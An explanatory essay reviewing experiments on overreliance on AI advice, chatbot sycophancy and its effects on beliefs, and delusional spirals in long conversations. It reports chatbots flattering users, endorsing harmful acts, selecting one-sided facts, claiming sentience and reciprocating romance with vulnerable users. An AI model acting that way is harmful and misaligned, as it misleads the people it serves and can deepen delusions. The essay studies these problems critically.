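In the first study, 314 people either answered questions alone or could choose to ask the AI about each one. Those who answered alone suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the study with 310 new people, using stored AI answers. This time the rates were 44% for people who answered alone and 3% for those who could ask the AI.

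The other three studies paid half of the participants 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, and did neither if they suspended judgment. Study 2 had 812 participants and also asked how confident they were. Study 3, with 843, dropped the confidence question because it might have encouraged guessing, and reminded people of the payment rule each time. In Study 4, with 853, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in a search engine.

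| Study | Suspended judgment, no AI | Suspended judgment, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of all six questions. In Study 2, unpaid participants with AI were right about a third as often as those without it, but they rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6. Among paid participants, average confidence was 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without.

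People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Some of them must therefore have given up answers they would have gotten right alone, in addition to answering questions they would otherwise have left blank.

All but two of the 18 stored answers were wrong. One called the turtle in the film *Momo* green, which the researchers accepted as correct, and another described the *Bend It Like Beckham* uniform as white with blue trim, which is partly right. Someone who copied every answer would have scored between about 6% and 11%, depending on how the researchers marked the uniform. Unpaid participants in Study 4 scored 7%, so they can't have rejected the advice and answered correctly very often.

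Payment helped somewhat. In Study 3 it reduced the average number of requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and in all three studies it raised the share of right answers among people with AI, but it made them only slightly more willing to suspend judgment. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people suspend judgment more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. They found no clear sign of weakening, as AI reduced suspended judgment by about as much whether or not people were paid.

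Under the payment rule, the average paid participant in Study 3 would have lost about 36 cents with AI and about 3 cents without it. These sums are small, but the basic fee was only 30 pence.

People who see an AI tool beside a question may assume that the researchers want them to use it and pass on what it says, which may explain part of the result. Their high confidence suggests that many actually believed the answers, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

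### Advisers with a track record

Participants in the film experiments never found out whether the advice was right, but someone who uses the same chatbot for months might learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's own answer in every group.

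The researchers told the AI adviser which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. Its errors were therefore not accidents, but the participants couldn't tell. In the first experiment, those whose adviser was always wrong thought it was about as likely to be mistaken as to have been told to mislead them.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation. On the last question, which they had been unsure about, the adviser persuaded 95% of them if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 other students did the same without learning the right answers. The figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the adviser's record made no difference when people didn't learn what it was.

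Many of these students were close to guessing on the last question, so they gave up little by switching answers. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test of the adviser's influence. Its last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer.

| Share of students who switched to the wrong answer | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
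|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The 67% are students who gave up a right answer for a wrong one, not students who followed good advice. They had good reason to trust an adviser that had been right four times out of four, and that trust made them easier to mislead. Matching trust to a source's reliability protects people from bad sources, but they can still be misled when a good source is occasionally wrong.

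The students who got no feedback could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. When the adviser contradicted them in the first four conversations, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But resisting a false answer did not make them warier of the adviser in the next conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

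Across all four experiments, arguing for the truth helped the AI only with people who were already confident. The AI was about 17 percentage points more likely to succeed when it argued for the truth if the person was 90% sure of their first answer, but only about one point more likely if they were 50% sure. This fits Mercier's view that people check claims against what they already believe, since people who know little about a question have little to check against.

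People sometimes followed the AI even when they doubted it. Students who had seen the adviser fail four times in a row rated their willingness to follow it in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them adopted its answer in the next conversation. People who liked thinking hard were more resistant, but those who claimed expertise in the subject were not. People also adopted the AI's answer more often when it opened with flattery, though the researchers did not deliberately vary the flattery.

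### AI and human advisers

The fourth experiment had 386 participants, recruited online. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and those who received advice always learned the right answer afterwards. They ended up with the AI's answer in 83% of conversations and the human's in 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When they disagreed with the adviser in the first conversation, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50%.

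People relied heavily on the AI from the beginning and became warier only when they saw it fail. In the last conversation, the AI won 90% of the time if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, so a perfect record helped them little, if at all.

Human advisers won much less often with false answers (33%) than with true ones (65%). The AI won 63% of the time with false answers and 78% with true ones.

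The human advisers in this comparison were ordinary participants, not experts. They had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them, and that answer contradicted their own about half the time. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the AI's. A chatbot might not have the same advantage over a doctor on a medical question.

### Rejecting right answers

Some students in the third experiment saw a one-line hint stating the answer instead of having a conversation. Without feedback, they accepted 25% of the right hints that contradicted them and 32% of the wrong ones. Their resistance is understandable because they had been confident about these questions, but it made them miss many right answers.

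Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* that people relied too little on an AI even when they knew it was accurate. They asked 373 people to judge whether short accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true. Each account came with a verdict from an invented AI lie detector, which was right either 89% or 54% of the time. The verdict appeared on a slider running from a confident "lie" to a confident "true", and participants answered on the same kind of slider.

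When the better detector called an account a lie, participants placed their own verdict an average of 17 points closer to "true" on the 100-point scale. When it called an account true, they moved only about 3 points the other way. The more confident the accusation, the further they moved from it. The scale may partly explain this last result, because a very confident verdict sits near the end of the slider, far from any moderate opinion. But it doesn't explain why people resisted accusations so much more than other verdicts.

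People's corrections to the better detector's verdicts made the results worse. The researchers scored how well each set of verdicts separated true accounts from lies, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The better detector alone scored 0.90, while people who used it scored 0.76, so they would have done better to copy its verdicts. With the poor detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector 0.54, a difference that may be due to chance.

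Loconte and colleagues suggest several reasons. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed further from its verdicts. People also tend to assume that others are honest, and accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences. The researchers describe an earlier study in which an algorithm detected lies with 69% accuracy, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

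Not using an AI is harder to classify, because its effect depends on how accurate the AI is. In Shaw and Nave's second study, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chatbot once or never. Without time pressure, these people solved 52% of the puzzles. More frequent users solved 80% when the chatbot was right and 20% when it was wrong, or about 50% on average. The people who ignored the chatbot did no worse on average because it wasn't accurate enough to help. With a more accurate chatbot, they would have solved fewer puzzles than the frequent users.

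Research on advice between people has also mostly found that people rely on it too little. According to a review that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, even when averaging it with their own would be more accurate.

These findings are compatible with the evidence of overreliance because the studies tested different kinds of advice. The lie detector gave a verdict without an argument, on a subject where people think they have good judgment. Few people could answer the film questions, and the AI supplied an answer. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, conversations changed 42% of final answers, while hints alone changed only 17%. The same person might therefore accept too much from a chatbot that explains itself and too little from a program that shows only a score.

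### Is following the AI a mistake?

Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a better source can be the best policy. Under the payment rule in the film experiments, following advice earns money on average if the advice is right more than half the time. Suppose a participant has found chatbots right about 80% of the time and thinks she has a 30% chance of guessing correctly. On average, she earns 6 cents per question by following the AI, loses 4 cents by guessing, and earns nothing by suspending judgment.

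I think sensible delegation to a reliable tool could still explain the results of Marcoccia and colleagues. They argue that it can't, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether it was sensible to follow the advice depends on what participants had reason to believe, and nobody told them that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong.

But this defense doesn't cover everything people did. When participants were paid, they asked the AI for less advice and got more answers right. If they had simply judged the AI to be the better source, payment should have given them no reason to consult it less, so some of them probably had doubts that they acted on only when money was at stake. It's even harder to defend the students who followed an adviser after seeing it fail four times out of four, because when a question has only two possible answers, they could use that record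 as a reason to choose the other one.

Deferring can also be reasonable and still cause harm. Someone who follows a usually reliable chatbot's advice and becomes ill from the wrong dose may have done nothing foolish.

These experiments used questions chosen so that the model would get them wrong. Their rates therefore show how often people follow a wrong answer, not how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. To estimate the latter, we would have to multiply the rate at which people follow wrong answers by how often the AI is wrong on the questions they really ask.

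In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash their film questions. All three were wrong about Monica's car but often right about the rest. As models improve, people will have fewer errors to follow, but they may follow a larger share of them, which would make each remaining error more dangerous. Suppose one model is wrong on 20 questions out of 100 and people accept half of its wrong answers, so they are misled 10 times. If a better model is wrong on only 5 but people trust it enough to accept 90% of its wrong answers, they are misled 4 or 5 times.

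The film experiments did not test how often people suspend judgment when the advice is usually right. I expect people would do so at least as rarely as the participants did, since they would have a better reason to accept the answer.

**The stakes were small.** The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments earned nothing extra for being right. People may well be more careful with their health or savings than with 10 cents, and the payment results support this. But Marcoccia and colleagues did not test larger sums, so their results don't show that the effect disappears once enough is at stake.

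People still rely too much on AI in experiments with more ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and had 77 people use it to rank survival equipment, summarize an article and plan a trip. Participants whose final work contained more of the errors tended to copy and paste whole passages and to skip reading the task carefully. Some hesitated over an error, asked the chatbot about it and accepted it anyway. But the researchers had told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it, so people with a free choice might have relied on it less.

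Outside the laboratory, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on math problems and what they learned from them, and interprets this as large-scale cognitive surrender. This supports the idea that people let AI do their reasoning in real life, but the harm it describes is lost learning rather than belief in false answers.

Everyday use is probably worse than the experiments in one respect, because people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. Jones and colleagues found that true answers had almost no advantage over false ones among people who were unsure, and that people learned to distrust a bad adviser only if they soon found out the right answers. That correction comes quickly for a traveler given the wrong opening hours, but it may never come for someone given a wrong account of a historical event.

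## Why people believe answers that meet an emotional need

Participants in the film experiments had no reason to hope that Monica drives a Fiat, but outside the laboratory people often care a great deal what the answer is. For example, a man who has quarreled with his sister and asks a chatbot whether he treated her unfairly hopes the answer is no.

People who ask a question want to be right, but an answer can meet other needs too. People want to feel valued, and a chatbot that calls their question insightful helps them feel that way, regardless of what it says next. They also want to make sense of events. A woman whose husband has died suddenly may find a definite cause easier to live with than not knowing, even if the chatbot guessed the cause. And people want company, which a chatbot can offer at any hour.

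In five studies with 3,075 participants, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) found that sycophantic AI immediately gave people emotional support and made them feel esteemed. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought out affirming answers. But many others found the flattery irritating, and one reported screaming inside after every reply that opened with praise.

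The best-known experiments on belief concern two of these needs, the wish to be right and the wish to feel valued.

### Wanting something to be true

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants. People can do it without noticing. In a classic 1992 experiment, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva for a fictitious enzyme deficiency, using a strip of paper that never changed color. The researchers told some students beforehand that a color change meant they were healthy, so the unchanged strip was bad news. They told the others that a change meant they had the deficiency, which made the same result good news. Students with bad news waited longer before they accepted the result, and more of them repeated the test.

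These students were willing to believe the bad news, but they demanded more evidence for it. Chatbot users may likewise accept welcome answers without checking them, and look up only the unwelcome ones.

Surprise is a less emotional explanation. Most students presumably expected to be healthy, so the bad result was more surprising, and it makes sense to check a surprising result. A famous 1979 study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper has the same problem. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, and both groups were more convinced by the one that agreed with them. But someone with good grounds for an opinion can reasonably doubt a study that contradicts it.

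In a 2011 study, David Eil and Justin Rao gave participants hints about how they ranked against others in intelligence or attractiveness, and told them how reliable the hints were. Participants could in principle calculate how far each hint should change their beliefs. They changed them about as much as they should have after good news, but not enough after bad news. Later experiments have not always found this difference. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this research in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), and say only that people "sometimes" give more credence to good news.

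The Barnum effect is people's tendency to take vague, mostly flattering statements as true of themselves. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer reported giving 39 of his students a personality test. A week later, he gave them all the same personality sketch, which each student believed was their own result. He had put it together mostly from an astrology book. The sketch included statements that they had abilities they weren't using and that they thought independently. On average, the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

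Most people probably do have abilities they aren't using, so the sketch wasn't exactly false. The students' mistake was thinking it described them in particular. Praise from a chatbot can mislead in the same way. A programmer in the Reddit discussions complained that ChatGPT had praised his question as the kind that separates knowing React, a programming tool, from truly understanding it. The same praise would fit almost any question about React. He wasn't misled, but a less confident programmer might have taken it as an assessment of his ability.

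### From wanting to believing

These tendencies are part of an argument that many researchers on sycophancy make in some form:

1. People believe an answer more readily if they want it to be true.
2. Chatbots that developers have trained on people's approval tend to give such answers.
3. People trust a source more after it has validated them.
4. So people believe comforting errors more readily than unwelcome truths.

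The second premise has the best evidence. It affects how often people get a comforting answer, but not how readily they believe a given answer.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models three kinds of messages and counted how often the models approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The first kind was ordinary requests for advice, where the models approved 48% more often than people did. The second kind was posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, limited to cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these. The third kind described harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models approved of 47% of them.

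Cheng and colleagues put the overall figure at 49% more than humans. This seems to be the average of the three results, so it is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. The counts for advice and harmful acts leave out answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which removed about 70% of the advice questions for the typical model.

Most of the models in this test are now old. One was GPT-4o, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But newer models still flatter. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked GPT-5.4-mini for feedback on the same arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a remark from the user. Among the comparisons that showed a difference, the feedback was more positive in 95% when the user said "I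 really like" the piece, and in only 2% when the user said "I really dislike" it.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies and found no sign that models were becoming more sycophantic over time.

Chatbots also seem to flatter people most where they are likely to want it. For *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had ten recent models respond to real conflicts and had models rate the responses. The models gave more flattering answers about conflicts in people's private lives than about conflicts at work. AISI similarly found more sycophancy on hobbies and social relationships than on medical and mental health questions.

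### Advice about real quarrels

Cheng and colleagues also tested how approval affects people. In one experiment, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone or got involved in someone else's business. They then discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The chatbot had instructions to treat the behavior of half the participants as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and that of the other half as the opposite.

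People who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right. They were 10% less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behavior. According to the 2025 preprint, they also rated the quality of the chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

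This supports the third premise, but it doesn't show that anyone came to believe something false. Nobody knows who was at fault in these quarrels, and some participants may have been right to feel better about their behavior.

Two other experiments, with 1,605 people, come closer. Participants imagined that they had written a Reddit post and that the forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a single answer that either approved or disapproved. Those who read the approving answer felt 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read the approving answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read the disapproving one. The forum's verdict is some evidence that the approving answer was mistaken, though a Reddit forum can be wrong.

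Tappin's objection applies to all these figures, since some of the difference may exist because the disapproval made some people feel worse than they would have felt on their own. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral answers, but found that people often read them as approval, which suggests that a chatbot can validate someone just by not objecting.

Trust also probably doesn't explain why the approving answers persuaded people. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers gave two groups the same AI-written text, but told one group that it came from a person and the other that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its answer lower, but it changed their judgments just as much. If approving answers persuaded people mainly through trust, they should have had less effect when people trusted the adviser less. However, approval had a stronger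 effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. Perhaps people need to believe that the adviser has no reason to take their side, and many did believe this. They called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often when it flattered them as when it didn't.

A warm, informal style made no significant difference to how right people felt. What mattered was whether the answer took their side.

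### Political opinions

People may have more evidence to argue about in politics than in a family quarrel. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views on gun control, challenged another's, and discussed gun control with a third group after receiving no special instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

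*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's views 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4 points, while the challenging one made views 2.3 points less extreme. These changes are small, but they came from a single short conversation. Afterward, people also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased.

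The researchers were surprised that the chatbot without special instructions did not make people's views significantly more extreme. An ordinary chatbot may flatter people enough to please them but not enough to radicalize them.

The third experiment separated validation from information. Its chatbots either agreed or disagreed with people, and either gave them facts or did not. Chatbots that agreed made people's views more extreme than chatbots that disagreed, but only when they gave facts. Validation explained how much people enjoyed the conversation, while the one-sided selection of facts explained the change in their views.

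In this experiment, people seem to have believed the welcome answer because it came with reasons, not because it was welcome, as the first premise suggests. The chatbot had picked only the reasons on their side. The emotional need still matters, but less directly. People enjoy validation and go back to a chatbot that provides it, and that chatbot then gives them a lopsided set of facts. Each fact may be true, so checking them one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

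Facts are easy to supply in a political conversation. The approving answers about quarrels contained few facts that participants didn't already know, but they still had large effects. They were less likely than the disapproving answers to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's perspective, so one-sided selection may have contributed to their effects too.

### How much flattery people accept

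Yu and Rau tested whether more validation always makes people trust a chatbot more. About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts, each followed by an AI's answer. The answers had five levels of validation, from lowest to highest: criticizing the user, staying neutral, giving polite but limited support, praising the user and taking their side, and glorifying them.

Readers trusted the AI most, and thought it most competent, when its answers were neutral or mildly supportive. Both ratings fell once the answers became flattering. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, but for personal conflicts about relationships it rose again at the highest level of flattery. So even glorification can seem kind when the subject is emotional enough, though it doesn't make the AI seem more competent.

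Yu and Rau's findings may be compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared only approval with condemnation and found that participants trusted the approving chatbot more. If trust rises and then falls as validation increases, people could trust a flattering answer more than a condemning one but less than a mildly supportive one. Yu and Rau's participants were also judging answers to somebody else's problem, and praise for a stranger probably looks more excessive than the same praise for oneself.

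Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did chat with the AI themselves, and they too disliked heavier flattery. They found a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Companies may therefore gain little from making their chatbots flatter more than they already do, although this doesn't mean they would gain from making them flatter less.

Some kinds of sycophancy put people off more than others. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people rate conversations between a user and a chatbot, and found that sycophancy had three parts. People thought well of chatbots that seemed excited to talk to the user, thought badly of obsequious ones (those that flattered too much and tried too hard to please), and had mixed views of uncritical agreement.

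Fawning is easy to notice and may make people more careful, but uncritical agreement can look just like an independent judgment that happens to be favorable. If a company removed only the gushing praise, its chatbot could become more pleasant and better trusted while still agreeing with everyone.

### When opinions don't follow approval

A chatbot can win people's approval without changing what they think. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The questions were whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

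People were less satisfied with the accurate version than with any other, and they trusted it less than the version without instructions. They rated its respectfulness at 3.66 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Yet it was by far the best at keeping to the truth in a separate test where a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Opinion changed | Opinion grew stronger | Confidence fell |
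|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 82% | 36% | 19% | 14% |
| No special instructions | 60% | 38% | 28% | 4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 36% | 28% | 7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 39% | 26% | 10% |

The first column of figures comes from the separate test, and the other columns show shares of the discussions. The rate at which people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions. This counts against the idea that people simply adopt whatever a pleasant chatbot tells them.

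It counts less against the argument about comforting errors, because a flattering AI does harm by leaving people's opinions unchanged or making them stronger. Among people who changed their opinions, about half of the changes after talking to the accurate version made the opinion stronger, compared with about three quarters after talking to the ordinary version. The experiment had only about 50 people per version, so this difference and the differences in confidence may be due to chance. Naveed and Fain also couldn't tell whether people disliked the accurate version because it disagreed with them or because of its tone when it disagreed.

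Conlon and Schwardmann have stronger evidence against the argument. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each, from a set of 30 that included dividing money between investments, forecasting share prices and deciding how much to give to another person. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to an AI. The AI was clearly sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to the AI than if they decided alone. If flattery entrenches people, they should have ended up further apart. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result without having seen it, 82% expected the opposite of what happened.

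The likely reason is that the chatbot still told people things they hadn't considered. On tasks with a right answer, talking to it made people more accurate. The more sycophantic version brought people together less than the less sycophantic one, but it did not drive them significantly further apart than having no AI.

Most of these decisions don't touch anyone's self-image, and it is easier to hear that a share price may fall than that you treated your sister badly, so the result should be applied to quarrels with care. But some tasks were moral, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between those and the rest. Ordinary flattery seems to do little harm when the chatbot also supplies relevant facts from both sides, though nobody in these experiments had spent months hoping for a particular answer.

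### How five agreements can mislead a rational person

A person can also be misled by a flatterer without any motivated reasoning. Suppose a woman has an idea for a business and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is good. She assumes that the chatbot agrees with good ideas 90% of the time and with bad ones 30% of the time. Agreement is then three times as likely if the idea is good, so by Bayes' rule each agreement should triple the odds:

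odds after *n* agreements = (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.3)ⁿ

The odds start at 1 to 9. After five agreements they are 27 to 1, which is a probability of about 96%.

Suppose the chatbot actually agrees with bad ideas 80% of the time. Each agreement should then multiply the odds by only 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125.

| Number of agreements | What she believes | What is justified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
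| 1 | 25% | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 75% | 14% |
| 4 | 90% | 15% |
| 5 | 96% | 17% |

Her arithmetic is correct, and she hasn't given the good news any extra weight. Her one mistake is about how often the chatbot agrees with bad ideas.

Even 17% is too high, because the calculation treats the five answers as independent. They come from the same model, probably in the same conversation, and a model that has just praised an idea is likely to praise it again. If the last four answers only repeat the first, they add no evidence, and the justified figure is 11%.

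She would learn more if the chatbot disagreed. It disagrees with 20% of bad ideas and 10% of good ones, so one disagreement should halve the odds that her idea is good, while one agreement should raise them by only an eighth.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove more generally that when a chatbot chooses examples to fit a user's theory, a rational user who takes them for a fair sample becomes steadily more certain without, on average, getting closer to the truth. They tested this with 557 people, who had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel more confident, but those numbers fit both rules and so don't show which is right.

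Among people who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and their confidence fell sharply as they went. When an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot chose the examples, only 5.9% found it, and confidence rose slightly. When the chatbot was instructed to praise people enthusiastically, 11.8% found it, which was no worse than with the ordinary version. As in the political experiment, the selection of evidence, rather than the praise, seems to have misled people. Nobody has much of an emotional stake in a rule about even numbers, so one-sided evidence can mislead people even when they don't care about the conclusion.

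Expecting flattery could help people protect themselves, but it may not be enough. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that their participants discounted the usual amount of flattery and reacted only to more than they were used to. But in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to show that even a perfectly rational user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic can spiral into a false belief.

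These results are compatible, because knowing that a chatbot may flatter is different from knowing how much it does. Suppose the woman with the business idea sees a 10% chance that her chatbot agrees with 80% of bad ideas. After five agreements, she should be about 65% sure that her idea is good, rather than 96%. If she puts that chance at 50%, she should be about 28% sure. A little suspicion helps a lot if she applies it to the answer she is reading. Real users may not, since *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot but not how much it swayed them.

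## Delusions that grow over long conversations

The woman with the business idea became almost certain after only five agreements. Some people have exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within a few months and come to believe they had awakened a conscious being or made a great discovery in physics.

Whether such a belief is a delusion depends on how firmly the person holds it. The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". If the woman drops her idea after a few customers turn it down, she was mistaken rather than delusional. Delusions may be persecutory (people are plotting against me), grandiose (I have a special power or mission) or erotomanic (a certain person is in love with me).

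Newspapers usually call these cases "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, points out that no such diagnosis exists. In psychosis, delusions come with symptoms such as hallucinations and disorganized speech, but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that people in the reported cases mostly have only the delusions. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom without implying a diagnosis.

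The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a 2023 editorial, when there were hardly any cases to discuss, that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. His reasons were that talking to a chatbot feels so real and that few people understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoia. Many users and relatives have since written to him about such cases, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

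### The feedback loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a chatbot's agreement could turn a passing thought into a delusion. Suppose a man's coworkers go to lunch without him, and he asks a chatbot whether they did it on purpose.

1. The chatbot, which training has made agreeable, treats his suspicion as reasonable and adds to it, perhaps by listing other ways coworkers exclude people.
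2. He takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable and neutral source, although the suspicion was his own.
3. He returns with more examples and more certainty. The model receives the earlier conversation as part of its input, so his certainty and its own previous agreement both make it likelier to agree again.
4. He spends more time with the chatbot and less with people who might tell him that his coworkers simply forgot.

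Folie à deux, "madness of two", is a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes the typical case in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. One person is psychotic, and a companion who sees hardly anyone else comes to share the delusion. Separating them is usually enough to cure the companion. With a chatbot, the user usually supplies the idea and the chatbot repeats it back.

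Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be most dangerous for people with mental illness. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, and people with social anxiety may prefer a companion that can't reject them. Isolated people also have fewer friends to check an idea with.

To test the loop, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 short conversations about the missed lunch, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. The more paranoid a message from either side was, the more paranoid the reply tended to be. But no human took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia. In an earlier version of the paper, Dohnány and colleagues (2025) conceded that much of their proposal was speculative.

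In the model by Chandra and colleagues, even a sycophantic chatbot that says only true things can start a loop in which a user's delusion grows, by selecting which facts to present.

### What people and chatbots wrote

Moore and colleagues obtained chat logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to chatbots. Some volunteered through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. About half the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel, and about half had discussed whether the AI was sentient. Six performed rituals, four felt they had supernatural powers, and three felt somebody was watching them.

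The researchers drew up 28 codes for things a message might do, such as expressing romantic interest. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and more than 80% of chatbot messages had at least one sign of sycophancy. Elsewhere the paper gives the sycophancy figure as more than 70%, perhaps because it averages over people instead of messages.

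The sycophancy codes include some fairly innocent behavior, such as restating what the user had said, which chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages. More worryingly, they ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%, and they often did both at once. When one user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might keep it from being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

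All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person and expressed friendship or love for it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, but people who are already attached to a chatbot presumably talk to it longer.

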